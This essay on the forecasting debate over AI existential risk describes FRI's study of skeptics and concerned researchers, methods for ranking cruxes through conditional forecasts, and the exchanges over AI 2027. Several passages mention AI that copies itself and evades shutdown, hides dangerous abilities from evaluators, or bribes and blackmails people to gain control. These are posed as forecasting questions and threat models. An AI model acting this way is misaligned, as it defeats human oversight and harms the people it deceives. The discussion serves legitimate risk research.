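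Critics offered several explanations. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant had noticed nobody with much machine learning expertise. Another said the discussions had faded as the tournament went on. FRI designed a second study partly to test these explanations.

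### Eight weeks in 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second study, which ran through April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10%. FRI found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

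Both groups forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it caused either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

The skeptics began by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy on why this could be the most important century in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in when arguments on the project's online forum turned combative. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project,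 and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Lohn's example of a skeptical and a concerned group, in the section on choosing futures, uses the same two starting medians. After two months the groups were still about 20 percentage points apart, though the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant ended up close together, at 2% and 2.4%. The skeptics' median rose while their average fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction.

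Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were suddenly taking the dangers of AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, which had little to do with the skeptics. One of these three halved their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth now thought it somewhat more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. So at most a few of these changes came from the discussions.

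The concerned participants also misjudged what would change their minds. They mostly expected particular new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several then lowered their forecasts because politicians had begun to pay attention. Sabien's warning that people can be wrong about their own cruxes seems to apply even to people who spend weeks looking for them.

FRI considered four explanations for the lack of agreement. The groups might have failed to understand each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things over a longer period, or had different worldviews that affect far more than their opinions about AI.

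### Whether they understood each other

After the project, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics' arguments for their own side included the many things that would have to go wrong before humanity died out, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the lack of real examples. The concerned group listed much the same points for the skeptics' side.

The skeptics understood the concerned group's views about as well. They knew that the concerned group thought AI was improving fast, that nobody knew how to align it, and that competition could make companies careless. They also listed an argument they found persuasive, that a terrible outcome deserves precautions even if it's unlikely. The concerned group mentioned this argument much less often, and it was not one of their main reasons for worrying. Someone who writes a scenario to convince opponents could lose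 track of the difference between what persuades them and the writer's own reasons, and the opponents might then reply to an argument the writer doesn't rely on.

Rosenberg and colleagues call these summaries moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the problem, which seems fair. But FRI asked participants only what they thought of the other group in general, not whether that group had understood them, which is the test in the first step of the procedure. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied, and some people added that the other side had misunderstood them. Temporarily thinking like an opponent also takes more effort than reading a fair summary, and it could be what changes minds.

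### Events before 2030

The two groups expected that learning what happens by 2030 would bring them only slightly closer together, which suggests that they don't mainly disagree about the next few years. Learning the answer to the best question they found, whether AI systems would prove able to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, would close only about 5% of the gap. The next section explains how FRI measured this.

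The groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about whether researchers could align AI, while the skeptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. For each group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. It would matter to the skeptics if superforecasters became worried, and to the concerned group if well-known alignment researchers became less worried. The alignment researchers' change of mind would make no difference to the median skeptic. One skeptic said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so their change of mind wouldn't be a good reason to change his own.

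Part of the result follows from arithmetic. A skeptic who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of soon raising that number to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Consistent skeptics must therefore expect most of what they learn to leave them about as unworried as before, so even a perfect list of questions would have shown only small expected changes in their forecasts.

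### The next thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the long run. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of the fields that matter to the economy.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, AI cutting the human population in half, and AI making life so bad that people would rate theirs below 4 out of 10 on average.

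| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each number is a separate median. The concerned group's medians imply a 40% chance of a bad outcome, and the skeptics' medians imply a 30% chance. Many of the skeptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk is a high risk.

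This agreement comes from adding milder disasters to the question and extending it past 2100. On existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the skeptics'. Adding the milder disasters while keeping the 2100 deadline reduced that ratio to less than five. But it widened the gap in percentage points from about 20 to 27, and only the longer period reduced that gap, to 10. Much of the agreement could also be about different events, since one person may be thinking of extinction in 2060 and another of widespread misery in 2700.

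The groups disagreed most about speed. FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants pointed out that AI could displace humans in this way without making things worse.

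The skeptics had several reasons for expecting extremely capable AI by 2100 but no loss of human control for another 350 years. They thought the remaining 5% of fields might include important work that still needed people, just as self-driving cars have struggled with rare situations. They also thought machines might take much longer to master physical work, which AI would need to control resources. Finally, people might choose not to use the most powerful systems widely. The skeptics gave this a median probability of 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. All of these arguments are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

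The concerned group replied that an AI able to do human-level research would speed up further research, so AI would soon be able to do the remaining tasks too. They added that it wouldn't need robots, because it could work through computers or by bribing and blackmailing people.

### Two ways to multiply

Some disagreements seemed to extend beyond AI. The skeptics trusted past examples and generally thought the world changes slowly, while the concerned group trusted multi-step arguments and often started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether human extinction or survival was the extraordinary claim.

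One concerned participant, using the alias Teshi, described the difference as a choice of which outcome to treat as the default. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and get a small chance of extinction, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive and get a small chance of survival.

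In an invented example, a skeptic lists five steps that must all happen for extinction, each with a 50% chance given the earlier ones, so the chance of extinction is about 3%. If a concerned forecaster lists five steps that must all happen for survival, with the same odds, the chance of extinction is about 97%. Both calculations are correct, but the two people assume different things about what happens when a step fails, and people rarely write this assumption down.

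This explanation has the weakest evidence of the four, because the evidence is mostly FRI's reading of what participants wrote. FRI did not measure anyone's worldview or check whether it predicted their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people who disagreed only about facts would have changed their minds when they learned new ones. But they also say that participants got little new evidence from talking to each other, so the lack of change in their forecasts doesn't show much about worldviews.

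### What limits the result

With only twenty-two participants, replacing one or two could change a median. FRI also chose people who strongly disagreed, so we can learn little from the study about the many people whose estimates fall between 1% and 10%, who might change their minds more easily. The concerned group came mostly through one funder and the community around it. Only the skeptics had extra suggested reading, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The results could have been different if the concerned group had received as much material on slow adoption.

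There was also no comparison group, and someone who had only read the news during those two months might have lowered their forecast just as much. The participants' own explanations show that the timing makes this a real problem. No one has a proven record of forecasting technology many decades ahead, so the numbers reflect what people believed and are not a good guide to the risk itself.

Research on consciousness shows a weakness of the procedure. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports on a project in which supporters of rival theories designed experiments together. Every theory had to make a prediction about each test, which can push the group towards tests that are peripheral to all of the theories. FRI's participants faced a similar problem because they needed questions that both sides could forecast and that would have clear answers by 2030, but their main disagreement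 was about what happens much later.

A journal version came out in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives its title as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". The 2024 report's title mentioned the "roots" of the disagreement and the method's "potential" and "pitfalls". The new title puts more emphasis on how people changed their beliefs and on the method's limits, which suits the evidence better.

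### How the 2022 forecasts fared

By 2025, some of the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September found that both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI systems then achieved. The guide is a secondary source and gives the wrong year for the tournament, so the 9.7% figure may be inaccurate.

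One question from the tournament offers an easy check on the general conclusion. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' date was about ten years too late and the experts' about five.

The forecasting error on the mathematics medal is a good reason to trust skeptical superforecasters less about the speed of AI research. It doesn't settle the larger dispute, because the skeptics in the 2023 study already put a 90% chance on very capable AI by 2100. They doubted that it would quickly take control or kill everyone, and a mathematics medal is little evidence about either. The error also gives the concerned group little support, since the experts were wrong in the same direction.

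### What scenario writers can take from it

The participants understood each other reasonably well, spent dozens of hours on the problem, and still disagreed. One interpretation is that they have different worldviews, and that their habits of reasoning matter more than any single event would. Another is that the answers to some questions would narrow the disagreement, but won't arrive by 2030.

The thousand-year forecasts support the second interpretation. Both groups agree that AI will become extremely capable and that it could go badly, so they seem to share much of their picture of the future. One skeptic said his view of the risk would differ substantially if the question covered the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

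But a later deadline doesn't always help. FRI also asked participants how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said this would make them more worried about an existential catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. They would disagree about what the growth meant even after it happened, which supports the first interpretation. Both interpretations are probably partly right, and the study can't show how much each contributes.

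Nobody in the study wrote a scenario, so the study can't show whether stories would have worked better than arguments. When asked for the skeptics' best arguments, one concerned participant wrote that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is not a good basis for a probability. Another wrote that there was no very concrete story in which everybody dies. Skeptics may well hold both opinions, in which case a scenario could give them the details they ask for without raising their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

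Most scenarios about AI concentrate on the next few years, where the two groups disagreed less than they did about what follows. A better story for these participants would begin on the day when AI outperforms humans in 95% of fields, which both groups expect this century. Each side would then write the next 30 years. The skeptics wouldn't have to start from nothing, because they told FRI which futures they find plausible:

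- AI remains a tool, with effects on the scale of the internet.
- AI systems act on their own, but human institutions or other AIs keep them under control.
- Humans and AI gradually merge.
- AI causes a collapse, and humanity recovers.
- Powerful AI exists, but people don't use it widely.

The concerned forecasters would write a scenario covering the same 30 years in which AI takes control long before the period ends. Comparing the scenarios should reveal the first event the groups disagree about, perhaps an AI getting people to build things for it. That event might not happen for decades, but researchers could look for an earlier, smaller version of it.

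The organisers should apply the procedure's first step more strictly than FRI did, by asking people whether they recognise the other side's account of their view. Both groups should also get the same amount of reading. Isch and colleagues suggest recruiting people close to a theory's main supporters when those supporters won't take part. For the AI dispute, that could mean inviting someone who mostly agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but has never defended their view in public.

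A neutral umpire with enough time is hard to find, and AI may be able to do some of the work. Mellers, the umpire in 2001, has returned to the method with Tetlock and 16 other authors. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used AI to assist opposing scientists in a dispute over how strongly members of a minority stand out to other people. In an exchange of scenarios, an AI system could list every event on which two stories differ, or draft questions for the participants to improve. The people whose view is summarized, not the AI, should decide whether the summary is fair, because some participants would be there precisely because they don't trust AI systems.

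## Turning branch points into conditional forecasting questions

A group can find out which of the differences between two rival scenarios are cruxes by collecting conditional forecasts, which are probabilities for one event given that another has or hasn't happened. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the points where the two scenarios part.
2. Turn each one into a dated question that an outsider could answer.
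3. Collect four probabilities for each question from each person.
4. Check that each person's four probabilities fit together.
5. Rank the questions by how much their answers would change people's beliefs, or the gap between them.

### From a disagreement to a question

When both sides have written scenarios, a careful reader can list the branch points in an afternoon. Software can help when the two sides have only made arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models sorted each guest's premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk from AI with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that couldn't both be true.

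The models found that 7,526 of 9,182 pairs contradicted each other, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once the pair settled a root. Claims about causes made up 40% of the roots but 29% of the premises, and forecasts made up 26% of the roots but 11% of the premises. Current facts made up 19% of the roots but 39% of the premises. So the guests argued less about what is true now than about what will happen and why, which is also what scenarios are about.

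These percentages depend on the models' judgement. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they didn't check the later decisions about which disagreements were roots. Nobody asked the guests what would change their minds, so the method produces only candidate cruxes.

One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people overstate the dangers, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. The models found seven disagreements, three of which were roots. One root was whether having many good AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. This is a question about causes, and nobody can look up the answer.

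A question whose answer somebody could look up might be: "By 31 December 2029, will a national cybersecurity agency report that an AI system kept running on computers it had no permission to use for at least 30 days after its developer tried to shut it down?" It has a deadline, a threshold and a source that settles the answer. It is much narrower than the original claim, because a month-long escape isn't a catastrophe. Both sides might find the answer uninteresting, which the group can check in the next step.

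### Four probabilities and a check

Call the ultimate question U, for example whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the candidate crux C. Each person gives a probability for U, a probability for C, a probability for U if C happens, and a probability for U if C doesn't happen. The usual notation is P(U), P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C). They have to satisfy this equation:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

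Suppose someone gives U a 2% chance and C a 20% chance, and says U would be 30% likely if C happened. The last two numbers imply that U is at least 6% likely, so at least one of the three is wrong.

In its 2023 study, FRI asked participants for three of the numbers and calculated the fourth, P(U|not C). Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 of the 647 sets of forecasts. Six were impossible, and the participants either declined to change them or gave new numbers that were also impossible. The other seven implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100% if the crux didn't happen, which the researchers assumed was a mistake. Asking for all four numbers takes longer but catches more errors, because three careless answers are usually consistent with some value of the fourth.

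### Two readers and two questions

In this invented example, two readers of the same pair of scenarios answer two questions, C and D.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| **Question C:** chance that it happens | 50% | 10% | |
| P(U) if C happens | 50% | 41% | 9 points |
| P(U) if C doesn't happen | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| **Question D:** chance that it happens | 50% | 50% | |
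| P(U) if D happens | 32% | 6% | 26 points |
| P(U) if D doesn't happen | 28% | 4% | 24 points |

C is a crux for both readers. They nearly agree about what C would mean, but A thinks C is five times as likely as B does. Once they know whether C happened, the gap between them falls from 25 points to 9 in either case. Both move in the same direction, becoming far more worried if C happens and less worried if it doesn't.

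Answering D would leave the gap between the readers at 26 or 24 points, so arguing about it would be a waste of time, even though it looks like a fair question and they agree on how likely it is.

### Value of information and value of discrimination

With only two questions, anybody can see which is better. To rank 30 questions across 20 people, FRI used two measures, which Rosenberg and colleagues define in an appendix. Both rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

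KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10, and the result is zero when p and q are equal. The value of information (VOI) is the average size of the change that one person expects from learning the answer to C:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

For Reader A, C has a VOI of 0.044 and D has a VOI of 0.0004, so C is about 100 times as informative. For Reader B, the values are 0.035 and 0.0005.

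These values are hard to interpret alone, so FRI also divides them by the maximum, which is what a person would gain from knowing for certain whether U will happen. That maximum is 0.265 for A and 0.086 for B, who is already fairly sure about U. C gives A 17% of the maximum and B 41%.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But in raw KL terms, the change from 15% to 18% is almost nine times as large. Dividing by what each person could learn reverses the order, giving about 5% for the change from 0.1% to 0.2% and 0.8% for the change from 15% to 18%.

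The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much the answer would change the disagreement between two people. Their disagreement at any moment is the KL divergence from A to B plus the one from B to A:

VOD = disagreement now − [P(C) × disagreement if C happens + P(not C) × disagreement if it doesn't]

A and B assign different probabilities to C, so the formula uses a compromise, the geometric mean of their odds. A's odds on C are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, which gives 1 to 3, or 25%. Their disagreement is 0.228 now. It would be 0.014 if C happened and 0.094 if it didn't, for a weighted average of 0.074. The VOD is the difference, 0.154, so they can expect learning whether C happens to remove about 68% of their disagreement. On this scale, 10% against 1% is a much larger disagreement than 50% against 41%, although both gaps are nine points.

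A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, because the two people expect to disagree less once they know the answer. If the VOD is negative, they expect to disagree more, and the question is a divergent crux. D's VOD is about −0.0015, which is too small to matter.

### Which questions ranked high

None of the questions FRI's participants found was as good as C. The table gives medians for some of them, all with answers due by 2030. The VOI columns show how much each person could expect to learn from the answer, as a share of the most they could possibly learn. The last column shows the share of the disagreement between a skeptic and a concerned participant that they could expect the answer to remove.

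| Question | VOI, skeptics | VOI, concerned | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median for extinction from AI reaches 5% | 1.15% | 0.43% | 0.57% |
| An evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% | 5.35% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 0% | 2.43% | −10.33% |
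| Two major powers officially at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% | 2.11% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| US law requires testing of AI systems before release | 0% | 0% | −0.03% |

The concerned group's top questions were all about alignment, except one about a great-power war. Its median member would raise their estimate of the risk from 25% to 40% if such a war broke out.

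Each participant's own best question scored higher than these group medians, reaching 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic. The ranking of the questions is also uncertain. When the researchers redrew their samples at random to see how much of it was luck, the concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but most of the skeptics' ranking was noise.

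Six questions, some on popular topics, had no value for the median person in either group. Four of them covered economic growth, compulsory testing, AI-written academic articles and hit apps, and AI becoming a partisan issue in the US. The other two were about whether AIs with very different goals would all seek power.

People can disagree strongly about whether something will happen without it being a crux. On the question about testing, the median concerned participant gave a testing law an 80% chance and the median skeptic gave it 10%, but neither would have changed their view of the risk on learning who was right.

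A question can also score zero because of its wording. Many participants thought 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising, since the American economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. Power-seeking mattered to both groups, but one of the questions about it required only four published demonstrations, which a concerned participant said would be easy to produce.

### The best convergent crux

The question that would bring the most pairs of participants closer to agreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find dangerous autonomous capabilities in leading AI systems by the end of 2030. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The evaluator would have to conclude that the systems can work out how to copy themselves, obtain resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. Participants answered a quick version and an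 hour-long version of the question, and one of the two was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

For the median pair, a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael, the forecasts were:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| P(U) if the evaluator finds this | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
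| P(U) if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the expected gap falls from 22.7 points to 21.48. They got this by applying the 5.35% fall in the KL measure to the gap in points. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the best question in the study would narrow this disagreement by about one point.

Almost all of that comes from Yael becoming less worried if nothing turns up, because Blake hardly moves. Other skeptics would move more. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but gives it only a 1% chance. Recalculating the skeptics' VOI with the concerned group's probability for the finding makes it about 120 times as large and moves the question from eighth to second place on the skeptics' list. The researchers suggest that the two groups could bet on a difference like this, since one side expects the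 other to be surprised.

The strongest divergent crux was the question about the five alignment researchers. Concerned participants would be much less worried if three of the researchers halved their estimates and a little more worried if they didn't, while most skeptics' views wouldn't change. Since both groups think this probably won't happen, they expect to end up further apart. A divergent crux helps explain the disagreement but doesn't help the groups reach agreement.

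### Conditional trees

A ranked list doesn't show how the answer to one question affects the others. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) tested a method that links the questions. An expert starts from the ultimate question and names an earlier event that would change their answer. They then say what they would most want to know next if the event happened, and what they would most want to know if it didn't. The result is a tree of questions in which each probability depends on the answers before it.

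Reader A's tree could begin with C. If C happens, A might next ask whether governments respond within a year. A gives that a 40% chance, and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% if they respond and 70% if they don't. The weighted average is the 50% in the earlier table. If C doesn't happen, governments have nothing to respond to, so that branch doesn't include the question.

Reader B can fill in A's tree with different numbers. If B accepts the 20% and the 70% but thinks governments have a 58% chance of responding, the average is 41%, which is B's figure for P(U|C). In that case, the nine-point gap that remained after C comes entirely from their different estimates of whether governments will respond. Sharing one person's tree works well when people disagree about particular numbers, but less well when they would have drawn different trees, so each side should draw its own before using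 the other's.

FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and some superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts on the resulting questions. On average, the questions with answers due by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This is encouraging, but popular questions are a low bar because most people who post them aren't trying to predict human extinction. The comparison measured how much superforecasters would learn from the answers, not whether the answers would bring opposed camps closer together.

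FRI put the best questions online for everybody. On Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on a public forecasting website, anybody can estimate the chance that AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. They can also forecast four earlier indicators:

- whether AI causes "administrative disempowerment" before 2030
- whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030
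- whether developers shut down an AI system before 2050 because it sought power
- whether an AI catastrophe happens before 2050 and meets an inadequate response

For each indicator, forecasters give one probability for the ultimate question if the indicator happens and another if it doesn't. Most question series lack these pairs.

### Questions attached to scenarios

Metaculus also has a series on AI 2027, which it wrote with advice from the AI Futures Project. The questions cover the scenario's milestones in AI capabilities, the race between the US and China, and government oversight, and readers can propose more. The Foresight Institute did something similar for its two AI Pathways scenarios and offered $5,000 in prizes for comments on the questions. Paying for comments is a good idea, because readers learn more about a crux from a forecaster's reasons than from the forecast.

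Forecasts on milestones show which scenario people find more believable and, eventually, which one was closer to what happened. They give a group's probability that a milestone C will be reached, P(C), but not what anyone would conclude from the outcome. A scenario's supporters could be right about every milestone and still not persuade critics who never thought the milestones mattered.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 shows how this can happen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which ran the survey. Half of the 421 forecasters expected that by 2030 there would be machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

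| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

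The forecasters predicted test scores better than effects in the world. Those who expected such machines before 2030 were also about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results gave neither group much reason to change its mind. One reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that some people who expect slow change, such as Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, may expect test scores to rise just as fast as Lifland does, but think the scores are weaker evidence of how close such machines are. For Erdil and Lifland, a question about next year's scores is like question D.

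The AI 2027 team also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It later said "more like 75%". If either pace held from publication in April 2025, the committee vote where the story branches would slip from autumn 2027 to early 2029 at 65%, or to summer 2028 at 75%.

Scenario writers rarely publish a grade like this, and more of them should. But the authors graded their own work, and a single pace suits things that rise steadily, such as revenue, much better than events like the theft of an AI model. Nobody had agreed beforehand what the number would mean, so supporters can say 65% of an extremely fast scenario is still very fast, while critics can say the scenario was wrong within a year. If each camp had written down in April 2025 what pace it expected, the grade could have counted as evidence for one of them.

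### How the numbers mislead

Vague questions cause problems well before they are resolved. One FRI question required four examples of AI models "demonstrating convergent instrumental subgoals", meaning that they pursue things like power because these help with almost any goal. A participant wanted to know who would judge this and called his own forecast "essentially meaningless". Forecasters may also use the same words for different events. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture an AI that defies a government, while a skeptic pictures a lab result that only technically counts.

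Even precise questions can fail. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for persuasion, but OpenAI then removed persuasion from its framework, so the question had no answer. Forecasters also predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, but in February 2026 OpenAI said the test was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. A question should name a fallback judge and a fallback measure.

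Very small probabilities are another weakness. One skeptic first put existential catastrophe at 0.0000001%, then changed it to 0.0001%, explaining that the first number was a typo. That correction alone reduces the measured disagreement with someone at 30% by about a third. Another skeptic described "endlessly arguing with myself over the appropriate number of zeroes". People who can't tell one in a million from one in a billion will also struggle to say how an event would change their forecast. Asking "one in how many?" may help a little, but a group should mostly ignore differences in rank that depend on the number of zeros.

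Some answers also change with the time people spend on them. Participants considered two escalating disasters caused by AI before 2030, with the second killing at least 100,000 people or costing at least $10 billion. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. After about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. The hour-long answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so neither median is very informative. Groups should use quick forecasts to discard bad questions and spend an hour on the few that remain.

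Correlated questions make a list of cruxes look stronger than it is. FRI's quick and hour-long questions about the evaluator's finding were each expected to remove more than 5% of the median pair's disagreement. They were nearly the same question, so knowing both answers would remove about as much as knowing one. The same goes for any two questions with a common cause, such as whether AI writes most new software and whether it runs its own experiments. FRI didn't ask how people would react to several answers at once, so nobody can add up its percentages. A group can get around this by building a conditional tree, asking its best question first and then having everyone rank the others again as if they knew the answer.

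Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about causes. A concerned participant, alias Ume, put the risk of existential catastrophe at 60%, but at 3% if an evaluator found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Ume reasoned that a dangerous AI clever enough to have these abilities would probably hide them during a test, so one that showed them openly would probably be on our side. Ume wasn't claiming that the abilities themselves would make anyone safer.

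Most participants seem to have answered this way, treating each event as a clue about what kind of world they would be in. Such answers can mislead anyone choosing a policy. Somebody might expect more danger in a future with strict AI laws because governments would pass them only after a fright, but that is not a reason to oppose the laws. Scenario writers can avoid the confusion by asking two separate questions: "What would you conclude if you learned that this law had passed?" and "How much would the risk change if somebody passed it tomorrow?"

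## What the 2025 exchanges over AI 2027 found

The dispute over AI 2027 is the closest thing to a full test of using rival accounts to find cruxes, although nobody planned it as one. Within about seven months of its publication in April 2025, critics had answered the story in detail, the two sides had debated in public, people from both had met at a workshop, and the two teams had written an essay together. By the end they could say fairly exactly where they disagreed, mostly because they had found that they agreed on several points that had seemed more likely to divide them.

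### Replies to the story, by the step they attacked

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, and the AI Futures Project published answers to some of the critics. The scenario depends on three steps: AI becomes good enough to take over AI research, the research then speeds up enormously, and one American company stays ahead throughout.

Critics of the first step mostly doubted that AI would be as useful as its test scores implied. Philip, who hosts the YouTube channel AI Explained, expected AI to beat people on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028. But he thought specialists and firms would guard the last pieces of expert knowledge, and that 80% reliability was far too low for dangerous work without supervision. Lifland, an AI 2027 author, replied in April that the team's forecast already allowed for a gap between benchmarks and the real world, though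 people could reasonably think the gap was bigger. Their disagreement was about how well benchmark scores measure real-world usefulness.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal (2025), criticizes the calculations behind that forecast. Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out, and by then had released a revised model, which titotal thought met some of the objections but not most. Lifland defended the model as flawed but the least bad one available. According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, much of this dispute is about how closely a model should match past data. That question is worth arguing about, but two people could settle it and still disagree about AI, especially since the AI 2027 team hadn't calculated its plot from the model.

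Steve Newman, who chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, objected to the second step. The team had estimated that without AI's help, research would take about a hundred years to reach superintelligence, and that AIs would get there in a year or so. Newman thought this conflicted with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast, the whole process goes this many times as fast:

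1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AIs did 95% of the research a thousand times as fast as people, but the other 5% took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only about 20 times as fast, and a century's worth would take about five years. To finish it in one year, no more than 1% of the work could stay at its old speed. Newman expected at least one such bottleneck.

The team endorsed an answer by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He imagined a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than normal. He expected pure mathematics to speed up more than a thousandfold, because the copies could do every task that people can. AI 2027 likewise has AIs surpass the best human researchers at everything before the steepest acceleration, so no difficult task would still depend on a person.

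Greenblatt accepted that computing power could still slow AI research, which needs experiments, unlike mathematics. He guessed that a typical employee of an AI company is about ten times worse at using computing power than the best one, and that AIs with much better judgement might be a hundred times better than the best. The objection that 2027 is too soon therefore contains two smaller questions, either of which would be better to argue about. One is whether AI will match the best researchers at everything, and the other is how far good judgement can make up for a shortage of chips.

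Max Harms doubted the third step. He expected many racing companies instead of one leader, and thought they would sell models as capable as the story's Agent-3 instead of keeping them in-house. The team answered that most industries have a leader, and that even a small lead would become a large one during an intelligence explosion.

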